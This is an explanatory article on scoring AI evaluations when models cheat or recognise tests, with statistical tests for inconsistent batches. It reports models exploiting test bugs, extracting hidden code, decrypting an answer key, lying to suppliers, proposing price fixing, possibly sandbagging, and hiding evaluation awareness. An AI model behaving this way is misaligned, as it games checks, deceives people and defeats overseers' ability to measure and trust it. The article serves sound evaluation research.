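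The pass rate also depends on how evaluators treat failed attempts to cheat. Suppose the model also tried to cheat in ten of the 60 runs that it failed. If the evaluators discard every run with an attempt, 25 passes remain out of 75 runs, and the rate is 33.3%. If they discard only the runs in which cheating succeeded, the ten failed attempts stay in the total, and the rate is 29.4%. Evaluators who report discarding cheating runs should therefore say whether they also discarded those in which the attempt failed.

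CAISI suggests that when cheating is rare, evaluators may be able to find the affected runs in the transcripts and discard them. When cheating affects many tasks, CAISI suggests they might instead add a check to the scoring system that automatically marks the affected runs as failures.

There are good reasons for this division. If a model cheats in one run out of 100 and passes 25 honestly, its score is 25% if the cheating run counts as a failure, 25.3% if it is discarded and 26% if it counts as a pass, so the choice hardly matters. If there are many cheating runs, discarding them would leave each model with a different set of tasks, because only some tasks have loopholes and some models use them more than others. Counting them as failures scores every model on the same tasks and doesn't reward developers whose models cheat. These advantages matter mainly for comparing models. Counting cheating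 runs as failures also assumes that the model could not have honestly solved any task it cheated on, so an assessment of whether it might be dangerous needs a second figure as well.

In security evaluations, the shortcut can itself be a dangerous skill. CAISI revised one prompt to warn that an agent will fail if it produces the required effect on a target server without using the specified software flaw. That rule makes sense if the evaluation measures whether models can exploit that flaw, but the owner of a real server would not care which route the attacker took. Evaluators who assess cyber risk could separately score whether the agent exploited the flaw and whether it produced the effect.

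### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice between these treatments made an enormous difference when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, under terms that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate the horizon, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

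1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

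| Treatment of cheating | Rate in the 100-run example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 25% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 29.4% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 40% | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the affected runs produced an interval whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work, which makes it a less reasonable compromise than it might appear.

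The interval is so wide because discarding Sol's cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. A strong model passes most short tasks, so the point at which its success rate falls to one half has to be estimated from the long ones. Without them, the curve depends on extrapolation. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version of METR's test suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

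Under this formula, the horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rate on long tasks. If a model succeeds in 80% of one-hour tasks and 53% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is roughly 10 hours. If it succeeds in 68% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon is about 95 hours, and at 72% it is about 680 hours. With 31 tasks of that length, four percentage points is little more than one task. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the curve. A sample with few failures on long tasks can produce a horizon of thousands of hours.

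METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only that figure would have thought Sol unremarkable, even though the same runs were also compatible with a much longer time horizon.

METR still concluded that Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and its independent measurement contributed little. Both sources are reasonable evidence, but the scores came from the developer, and a trend does not reliably show whether a particular model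 departs from it.

METR could close the loopholes and repeat the affected runs, which would help with Sol but might not help for long. When METR revised its suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on, but Sol still found ways to cheat.

### Cheating as evidence of conduct

When evaluators exclude a run from a capability score because the model cheated, they should still count it as evidence of the model's propensity to misbehave.

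METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of sabotage, listed cheating on METR's own capability tasks among the model's clearly misaligned behaviours. METR had found 19 cheating runs for Opus 4.6 and five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but the comparison is weak because it had used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, likely over twice the rate of Opus 4.5, though METR called that comparison "not rigorous" too. These cases contributed to METR's suspicion that Anthropic's tests had missed other misconduct. METR would have had less reason for that suspicion if it had deleted the runs as invalid measurements of skill.

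The propensity rate should include failed attempts to cheat, because they show the same willingness as successful ones. In the 100-run example, the model tried to cheat in 25 runs, so the rate is 25%, however the evaluators treat those runs in the capability score.

Evaluators should record what the model was told, because searching for an answer online after an explicit ban is worse than doing so without one. According to Transformer, OpenAI attributed Sol's misbehaviour to overeagerness and to reading users' instructions too permissively. This would explain many shortcuts without any intention to deceive, but uploading a user's data without permission harms the user whatever the model's intention. According to METR, the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions given and on whether the tasks have loopholes,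 so it can't be read as the rate at which the model will break rules at work.

METR found Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI itself detected and reported incidents, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR said that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The reassurance is limited, since catching obvious misconduct shows little about whether OpenAI would catch a model that hid its misconduct carefully. METR says that testing a model before release cannot settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

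### An answer key that the model decrypted

Cheating and evaluation awareness occurred together on BrowseComp, which tests how well an agent can find information on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, briefly reports that Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and decrypted the answer key to get the correct answers.

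Such a run is worthless as a measurement of web search, but it is unusually informative about the model. It shows that the model could recognise a specific test and decrypt the protected answers, and that it was willing to use them. An evaluator who recorded only a failure on a search question would lose this evidence.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp scores after an improved detection system found unintended solutions that the original system had missed. For the best single-agent score, Anthropic marked three answers as incorrect, which lowered the result from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent version, it found 11 unintended solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model answered eight of the 11 correctly without the leaks, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

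Anthropic made the same corrections for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It marked nine single-agent answers as incorrect, which lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It also repeated 11 multi-agent questions. The model got five of them right, and the multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

When the questions were repeated without the shortcut, 13 of the two models' 22 answers (59%) were still correct. Marking all 22 as failures would have understated the models' ability, and marking them all as successes would have overstated it. Discarding them would also have overstated it, by assuming that the models do as well on these questions as on the rest, where they scored above 80%. The gap may exist because models are more likely to come across or look for leaked answers when a question is hard. Twenty-two answers are too few to establish a general rate, but they illustrate why,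 when there is time, closing the loophole and repeating the run is better than choosing among the three treatments.

The corrections also show that reported scores depend on how well cheating is detected. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its scores for the other configurations may still include cheating that the first system missed. All the changes were smaller than one percentage point, but on a test with a few dozen tasks, the same number of missed cases could move a model across a red line.

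### Removing the runs in which the model mentions a test

A model that recognises a propensity evaluation as a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Evaluators can respond by excluding every run in which the model's output or reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 runs, and the model mentions a test in 400 of them. It acts unsafely in two of those 400 runs (0.5%) and in 18 of the other 600 (3.0%). Excluding the 400 runs raises the reported unsafe rate from 2.0% to 3.0%.

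This errs on the side of caution, and 3.0% may well be closer to the rate in ordinary use. But the change doesn't isolate the effect of awareness. Models probably mention tests most often in contrived scenarios, which may also differ from other scenarios in how strongly they encourage misbehaviour. If so, the filter changes the mix of scenarios as well as whether the model knows it is being tested. Evaluators can check for this by comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't, within the same task.

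The same filter can make a model look safer. If the model had mentioned a test in the 18 unsafe runs, a developer could have argued that it was only playing along with an obvious fiction.

| Where the unsafe runs occur | Model mentions a test (400 runs) | Model does not (600 runs) | All 1,000 runs | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where it is silent | 2 (0.5%) | 18 (3.0%) | 2.0% | 3.0% |
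| Mostly where it mentions a test | 18 (4.5%) | 2 (0.3%) | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The role-play argument has some force, because players of poker and strategy games deceive each other without being dishonest people. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers, proposed fixing prices with its competitors and considered withholding a $3.50 refund it had promised a customer. METR counted the model's deception as misaligned behaviour, but found it less worrying because the model occasionally indicated that it thought it was in a game.

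But "occasionally" does not cover every lie the model told, and a remark about a game doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. Models can also mistake a real setting for a simulation, so an agent that lies whenever it believes it is in a simulation will lie to real customers if their situation looks artificial enough. Anthropic took the result seriously enough to warn developers about prompts that tell Opus 4.6 to maximise a single measure of success.

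As with other exclusion rules, evaluators should fix this filter in advance and apply it whether the model behaved well or badly. Publishing the rates for both the excluded and the retained runs, with the total number of runs in each group, takes almost no extra work and prevents anyone from reporting only the more favourable rate.

### Why silence does not mean that the model was unaware

The filter relies on the assumption that a model that does not mention a test has not noticed it. Evidence from Opus 4.6 suggests this assumption is poor. AISI tested an early version of the model for willingness to sabotage safety research, and Anthropic published the findings. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6 and two earlier models.

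| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests about a fifth as often as its predecessors, yet it was better at recognising them when asked about the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Excluding runs in which the model mentioned a test would have removed about 11% of the earlier models' runs but only 2.3% of those from Opus 4.6, so the filtered rates would not be comparable.

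These recognition scores show what the model could tell when asked, but it might not have considered the question during an ordinary run. Anthropic therefore looked for unspoken awareness inside the model. It took 50 random tokens from each transcript of a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, and used another model to describe what Opus 4.6 was representing at each one. It found very high rates of unspoken evaluation awareness, which probably overstate the problem because Anthropic chose one of its less realistic scenarios and counted a run as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested it. But even a much lower rate would undermine a filter that relies on what the model says.

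In the first version of the 1,000-run example, suppose the model silently recognised the test in 200 of the 600 remaining runs and behaved unsafely in 0.5% of them, the same rate as when it mentioned a test. Those 200 runs would contain one unsafe run. The other 17 unsafe runs would come from the remaining 400, a rate of 4.25% instead of the filtered 3.0%. The evaluators could not identify those 400 runs from the transcripts.

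Models may increasingly recognise tests without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that later Opus models will recognise tests better and mention them less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because the fact will be too obvious to need stating. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 when Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined it. OpenAI cautioned that Sol might have noticed the tests without saying so. Fewer mentions could therefore mean either that a model is less aware of being tested or that it is better at hiding its awareness.

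A model that recognises a test can also distort capability evaluations by deliberately doing badly to avoid new restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, and researchers who read the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging. They also compared successive versions of Opus 4.6 on around 200 tasks and found eight on which a later version did clearly worse. Refusals explained three of the eight, and two had no clear explanation, though Anthropic thought the cause was harmless. It acknowledged that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could escape these checks. Excluding runs in which the model mentions a test would not help, because a model hiding its ability would have good reason not to mention one.

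### Why Apollo Research gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo also tested Opus 4.6, receiving one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo did not believe that it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and stated, in a summary that Anthropic published, that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

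A clean result would have meant little because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. For example, an unsafe model might misbehave in 30% of the scenarios it believes are real, but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. Its chance of behaving well in all of ten scenarios would be about 3% if it believed they were real and about 90% if it recognised them all as tests. Ten clean runs would therefore be strong evidence that a model is not unsafe in this way if it believed the scenarios were real, but almost no evidence if it recognised them as tests. Apollo could truthfully have published "no egregious misalignment found", but this would have reassured many readers without good reason.

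Anthropic's presentation of this episode is open to criticism. The system card gave it a short subsection and described the engagement as inconclusive, while the summary at the front called Opus 4.6 a well-aligned model. A specialist's failure to get a clear signal is a reason to doubt other tests that rely on simulated scenarios, including Anthropic's own. The system card was public by 6 February, 13 days after Apollo first received the model, which left little time for the experiments Apollo thought necessary.

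In Anthropic's defence, it published Apollo's statement in full, said it wanted to work further on the problem, and ran its own experiments on evaluation awareness. Its later *Sabotage Risk Report* is less clear. The report claims that Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals, and lists "external testing" among the grounds for this without naming the testers. The phrase need not refer to Apollo, because AISI had also tested the model and found no research sabotage, but somebody who reads only that claim can't tell that one of the outside testers had declined to count its own results.

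More generally, METR thought that Anthropic's evidence was weaker because it relied on artificial scenarios, which METR expected models to recognise, without a deep analysis of evaluation awareness. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, but was unsure about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It was more confident overall because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The model's ability to recognise tests did not undermine this evidence in the same way, because it came from real use.

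### Changing the model or the test instead of the sample

Instead of excluding runs, a developer can try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6. It gave the model pairs of prompts, only one of which indicated a test, and recorded the model's internal activity for each. The difference between the two recordings gave a direction associated with evaluation awareness. Anthropic then weakened activity along that direction while the model took the safety evaluations, and compared the results with those from suppressing unrelated directions.

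One of the four directions Anthropic tried had a clear effect in automated audits of the model's conduct. The model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests or following harmful instructions from an operator. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. In scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, its rate of misconduct stayed near zero. Its scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly, so Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging there.

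Suppressing the model's awareness provides better evidence than a filter, because the evaluators change the awareness themselves and keep every scenario in the total, so the aware and unaware runs come from the same tasks. But in the blackmail scenario, suppression almost eliminated spoken awareness while unspoken awareness remained fairly high. Anthropic also suggests that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing that thought could make the model behave worse than it would in real use. Outside evaluators also can't use this method unless the developer gives them access to the model's internal activity.

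The other approach is to make the test harder to recognise. Transformer describes a method called deployment simulation, in which OpenAI took a sample of real conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.6 Sol respond instead. On coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, Sol did something in about 0.25% of cases that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Because the situations were real, OpenAI did not have to drop any runs for looking artificial.

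The high-stakes opportunities that safety evaluators worry about most are rare in real conversations. If a model would take some dangerous action in one task out of 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Invented scenarios can present that opportunity in every run, but they are easier to recognise as tests. Evaluators can measure how recognisable they are with AISI's test, which uses pairs of conversations. Opus 4.6 picked out the evaluation 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Evaluators who revise their scenarios can see whether the figure moves towards 50%.

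## Testing whether results disagree by more than chance

A batch of runs can contradict the others even when every run in it looks valid. For example, the model might misbehave several times as often as in earlier batches, even though the servers worked, the grader was sound and nobody found cheating. Evaluators then need to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it is, the results have internal tension, and the batch that disagrees with the rest is the discrepant subset.

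Suppose a propensity evaluation consists of four batches of 250 runs, with 5, 6, 4 and 25 unsafe outcomes. The overall rate is 4%, but the first three batches have rates of about 2% and the fourth has a rate of 10%.

### A test of all four batches

The chi-squared test starts from the assumption that the batches share one rate and measures how far the counts depart from it. At a shared rate of 4%, each batch should have about 10 unsafe and 240 safe outcomes. For each of the eight counts, the evaluator calculates

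(observed − expected)² / expected

and adds up the results.

| Batch | Unsafe outcomes | Rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.4% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 25 | 10.0% | 23.4 |
| All | 40 | 4.0% | 31.5 |

The total has 3 degrees of freedom, because once the overall rate is fixed, only three of the four batches can vary freely. If the batches shared a rate, the total would average about 3, and it would reach 31.5 or more in about 7 out of 10 million evaluations. This is the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a disagreement at least this large. The first three batches tested on their own give a total of 0.4 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.82), so they agree well.

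Medical researchers use a close relative of this test, Cochran's Q, to check whether clinical trials of the same treatment agree. Q adds up the squared differences between each trial's result and the average, giving more weight to the more precise trials. According to *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations*, researchers typically treat Q as significant at p < 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05, but the test still has very little power when there are few studies.

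### How large the disagreement is

A tiny p-value shows that chance is a poor explanation, but not how much the batches differ. Medical researchers often add I-squared, which is

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

where *k* is the number of batches. Here it is 28.5 / 31.5, or about 90%. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, describe it as approximately the share of the variability in results that comes from real differences and not from sampling error.

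Physicists use the Birge ratio, the square root of Q / (k − 1). Here it is about 3.2, which means the four rates are scattered about 3.2 times as widely as chance predicts. The p-value, I-squared and the Birge ratio are all calculated from Q, so a report that gives all three is presenting the same evidence in three forms.

Higgins and López-López stress that I-squared measures the differences between results only relative to sampling error, so it rises as studies get larger. People often misread it as the size of the differences. If the batches had 50 runs each, with 1, 1, 1 and 5 unsafe outcomes, I-squared would be 52%. With the same rates and 2,500 runs each, it would be 99%. To estimate the size of the differences, evaluators can subtract the variance expected from chance from the variance of the four rates and take the square root. For the original batches, this gives a between-batch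 standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points.

I-squared is also unstable when there are few studies, and it depends on how the analyst estimates the variances. For 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, Higgins and López-López obtained values from 47% to 94% using different estimators.

The choice of weights matters especially when unsafe outcomes are rare. The standard formula for Q weights each result by the inverse square of its uncertainty, so a batch that happens to have few unsafe outcomes looks more precise than it is. If the evaluators calculated each batch's uncertainty from its own rate, Q would fall from 31.5 to 17.2 and the weighted average from 4.0% to 2.5%. A batch with no unsafe outcomes would appear to have no uncertainty. Using the shared rate for every batch, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

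### Comparing the fourth batch with the rest

The chi-squared test doesn't single out a batch. To do that, evaluators can compare the fourth batch's 10% with the 2% in the other 750 runs. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 250 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 750) = 0.020

or about 2 percentage points. The difference of 8 points is therefore about 4.1 standard errors from zero (z ≈ 4.1), and chance would produce a gap that large about 5 times in 100,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 12 points. If the evaluators instead calculate the standard error on the assumption that both groups share the 4% rate, z is 5.6. That version is closer to the chi-squared test, while the first is better for estimating the size of the gap.

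Both calculations rely on approximations that become poor when counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to use an exact test if any expected count is below about five. In the smaller version, with 50 runs per batch and 1, 1, 1 and 5 unsafe outcomes, the expected count is only two per batch. An exact test takes the total of eight unsafe runs as given. If the batches share a rate, any eight of the 200 runs are equally likely to be the unsafe ones, and at least five would fall in the fourth batch 2.5% of the time. The approximation with a shared rate gives 1.2%, which makes the evidence look about twice as strong as it is. If there are too many batches to count every arrangement, a computer can shuffle the batch labels thousands of times and record how often the shuffled results disagree at least as much as the real ones.

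### Results that arrive over time

Developers often test a model for weeks and look at the results as they come in. If they repeat an ordinary statistical test after every batch, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests account for these repeated looks at the data.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart is a simple way to detect a rise in the rate of unsafe runs. The evaluators choose a rate they consider normal, say 2%, and a higher rate they would want to detect, say 5%. The chart starts at 1. After an unsafe run, they multiply the value by 2.5, because such a run is 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate. After a safe run, they multiply it by 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. If the value falls below 1, they reset it to 1, so that a long series of safe runs does not delay detection of a later rise. They raise an alarm when the value reaches a threshold, say 1,000. The usual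 version adds the logarithms of these factors, which explains the name.

If the chart is at 1 when the fourth batch begins and every tenth run is unsafe, the alarm comes at the 110th run. The evaluators would know about the change before finishing half the batch.

With a threshold of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 runs, as long as the true rate is 2%. This guarantees only the average, so a long enough evaluation will eventually produce a false alarm. If false alarms came at random with an average wait of exactly 1,000 runs, about 63% of 1,000-run evaluations would contain one. If the model's true rate were a steady 4% instead, the chart would tend to climb and eventually raise an alarm even though nothing had changed.

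A betting test of exchangeability doesn't need a known rate. Results are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. In the test that Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use in *Retrain or not retrain*, the tester starts with a capital of 1 and can make only bets that are fair if the results are exchangeable. The capital is therefore unlikely to grow large unless the order matters.

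When each run is scored as safe or unsafe, the evaluator counts the unsafe runs, *k*, among the first *n*, including the newest. The evaluator then draws a random number between 0 and *k*/*n* if the newest run is unsafe, or between *k*/*n* and 1 if it is safe. Under exchangeability, the newest run is as likely as any other to be one of the *k* unsafe ones, so the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing each run, the evaluator bets that the number will not be evenly spread in this way. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (Vovk, 2021) uses bets with two settings, *a* and *b*, which multiply the evaluator's capital by *b*/*a* if the number is at most *a* and by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*) otherwise. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average factor is exactly 1.

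When the fourth batch begins, the evaluators have seen 15 unsafe outcomes in 750 runs. Suppose they had planned from the start to bet on a 10% rate in this batch. With *a* at 2% and *b* at 10%, an unsafe run multiplies the capital by about 5 and a safe run multiplies it by about 0.92. They raise *a* as the expected overall rate rises. If every tenth run is unsafe, the capital passes 20 at the fifth unsafe run and 100 at the seventh. It reaches several hundred thousand by the end of the batch.

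If the results are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches a threshold *c* is at most 1/*c*. A threshold of 20 therefore gives at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a threshold of 100 at most a 1% chance, however often the evaluators look. The threshold of 20 can be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) uses simulation to lower it to about 11 for one test of 200 observations, still aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the lower threshold lacks the unconditional guarantee.

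Testers don't know in advance how a rate will change, so they spread their bets and win less. Vovk simulated 10,000 outcomes whose rate rose from 10% to 40% halfway through. A tester who knew this would have finished with capital of about 10²⁵⁶, while a practical strategy that had to guess finished with about 10¹⁹⁵. Both are overwhelming evidence of a change, but with only 250 runs, the loss from guessing could determine whether the test raises an alarm. Evaluators know when each batch starts, so they only have to guess the new rate. If they divide their capital equally among five guesses, they end with at least a fifth of what they would have had by betting it all on the best one.

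A tester also tends to lose capital while nothing is changing and must win it back before raising an alarm. Vovk and colleagues solve this by applying CUSUM to the capital, so that growth is measured from the capital's lowest point. The guarantee then changes from a limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm to an average wait of at least *c* runs before one.

Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, describe a betting game that is easier to follow. The tester learns the outcomes of two successive runs but not their order, and bets on the order only if one run is safe and the other unsafe. Under exchangeability, both orders are equally likely. This game can reveal that unsafe runs tend to follow one another, but it would miss a rise in the unsafe rate from 2% to 10% between batches, because the order within each batch would still be random. Evaluators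 could instead pair each run in the fourth batch with the corresponding run in the third. When only one run in a pair is unsafe, they would bet 75% of their capital that it came from the fourth batch and 25% that it came from the third. A correct bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it. If no pair contains two unsafe runs, there are 25 correct bets and four wrong ones, and the capital grows about 1,600-fold.

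Any of these tests can detect a real difference that has nothing to do with the model or the setup. If evaluators run the easy tasks first, for example, scores will tend to fall over the run. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises shuffling the order of trials so that drifts in the environment don't line up with the factor under study. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related problem, where exchangeability (the assumption that order doesn't matter) can fail because the scores come from the same model that the test monitors, and that model is still learning.

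### Results summarised by a fitted model

Some evaluations produce a curve instead of a rate. METR's time horizon, for example, comes from a curve with two parameters, the horizon and the steepness. Evaluators then have to check whether one fitted curve can describe all the data.

In a posterior predictive check, evaluators fit the model, use it to simulate new results many times, and compare the simulations with the real results. The simplest model has a single rate of unsafe outcomes for all four batches. The evaluators draw a plausible value of that rate given the data, simulate four batches of 250 runs, and record the largest number of unsafe outcomes in any batch. Only about one simulation in a thousand produces a batch with 25 or more, so the single-rate model fits badly. For METR's curve, the evaluators could compare simulated and real successes on the longest tasks.

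This check is lenient because the fourth batch helped set the rate it is compared against. If the evaluators estimate the rate from the first three batches alone and use it to predict the fourth, the chance of 25 or more unsafe outcomes falls to about 3 in 10 million.

Cosmologists have a similar problem on a larger scale. They estimate the same properties of the universe from different surveys and want to know whether the surveys agree before combining them. One measure is the evidence ratio,

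R = Z(A and B) / (Z(A) × Z(B))

where Z, the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over every parameter value that the analyst considered possible beforehand. Handley and Lemos (2019), in *Quantifying tensions in cosmological parameters*, interpret R as the factor by which knowing one dataset raises or lowers confidence in the other. A value far above 1 indicates agreement, and a value far below 1 indicates tension.

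If A is the first three batches, B is the fourth, and any rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, R is about 1 in 20,000. If the analyst had allowed only rates up to 20%, R would be about 1 in 100,000. With the same data, a narrower prior (the range of values considered plausible beforehand) makes R smaller, because close agreement counts for more when a wider range of results was plausible. Both values here indicate tension, but in less extreme cases the prior can determine whether R indicates tension or agreement. When Handley and Lemos compared the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies, with the Planck satellite's measurements of radiation from the early universe, narrowing the prior reduced R from about 18 to about 0.15.

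A wide prior can therefore hide a disagreement, and a developer who wanted to report that its batches were consistent could choose one. Handley and Lemos suggest treating datasets as being in tension if any reasonable prior makes R significantly less than 1. They also propose a measure called suspiciousness, *S*, which removes most of the prior's influence:

log S = log R − log I

Here *I* is the information ratio, which measures how unlikely the datasets were to match given the width of the prior. Widening the prior raises *R* and *I* by the same factor, so *S* stays the same. In the comparison of the two surveys, log *S* varied only between −2.8 and −3.5. When the uncertainties are bell-shaped and the datasets share *d* parameters, *d* − 2 log *S* follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value. Handley and Lemos call p-values below about 0.05 moderate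 tension and those below about 0.003 strong tension. The p-value for the two surveys was between 0.014 and 0.032, depending on the prior.

For a single rate, suspiciousness adds nothing to the simpler comparison. With one parameter, d − 2 log *S* equals z², so a z of 4.1 gives a log *S* of about −7.8 and the same p-value as before. Suspiciousness is useful when there are several parameters. Suppose one batch's estimate of the horizon is one standard error higher than the other's, and its estimate of the steepness is one standard error lower. Neither difference would stand out if checked alone, but if errors in the two estimates usually go in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9, the two differences together have a p-value of about 5 in 100,000.

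Cosmologists have also used suspiciousness within a single survey, which is closer to comparing batches of one evaluation. *Interpreting Internal Consistency of DES Measurements* (2020) applies it to parts of the Dark Energy Survey and notes that the dependence on the prior disappears completely only in restricted cases, such as flat priors with bell-shaped likelihoods. According to *unimpeded* (2025), every such measure also depends on the model being fitted. If METR's curve has the wrong shape, batches with different mixtures of short and long tasks can appear to disagree by more than chance even when nothing is wrong with either.

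### Subsets chosen because they look odd

The p-values for the fourth batch alone assume that the evaluators had a reason to single it out before seeing the results. If they picked it because it looked odd, those p-values are too low. With 20 independent subsets and no real differences, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An evaluator who divides 1,000 runs by date, language, prompt format and host can easily create 20 subsets, although they would overlap.

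A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of subsets that the evaluators could have picked. With four batches, a p-value of 5 in 100,000 becomes 2 in 10,000, which is still strong evidence. In the smaller version with 50 runs per batch, the exact p-value of 2.5% becomes 10%, too high to count as strong evidence. The correction works only if the number of available subsets is known, and evaluators who explored the data freely usually don't know it. They can still collect 250 new runs under the conditions of the fourth batch and test those alone, since nobody chose the new runs for their results.

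### Repeated runs on the same task

The calculations so far treat the 250 runs in a batch as independent. If a batch consists of 25 tasks run ten times each, those runs are not independent, because a task that provokes misconduct once will probably do so again. The fourth batch's 25 unsafe outcomes might come from only three tasks.

Krishnamachari calls this error pseudoreplication and gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million data packets in one run. The packets share a single random seed and a single network layout, so the researcher has only one experiment.

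For repeated runs, a standard correction divides the chi-squared total by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same task. If the batches contain different tasks, with ten runs on each and a correlation of 0.2, the total falls from 31.5 to 11.2 and the p-value rises to about 0.01. At a correlation of 0.5, the total is 5.7 and the p-value is about 0.13. The same 40 unsafe outcomes can thus be overwhelming evidence of a disagreement or no evidence worth mentioning, depending on how they are spread over tasks.

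Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent unit to one number before testing, which here means one unsafe rate per task. Using the same tasks in every batch and comparing the batches task by task is better still, because this cancels out differences in how provocative the tasks are.

### Rare outcomes and low power

A test may find no disagreement only because there is too little data. In the main example, the rate rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%, and every test detected the rise. Suppose instead that it rose from 0.4% to 2%. The first three batches together would have about three unsafe outcomes and the fourth about five. An exact test at the 5% level would miss this fivefold rise about 40% of the time, even if the evaluators had chosen in advance to test the fourth batch. It would detect a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8% only about 9% of the time.

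Severe misconduct is usually rare, so the tests have the least power for the results that matter most. A developer should not cite a p-value of 0.4 as proof that its batches agree. An interval for the difference is more informative because it shows how large a gap the data still allow.

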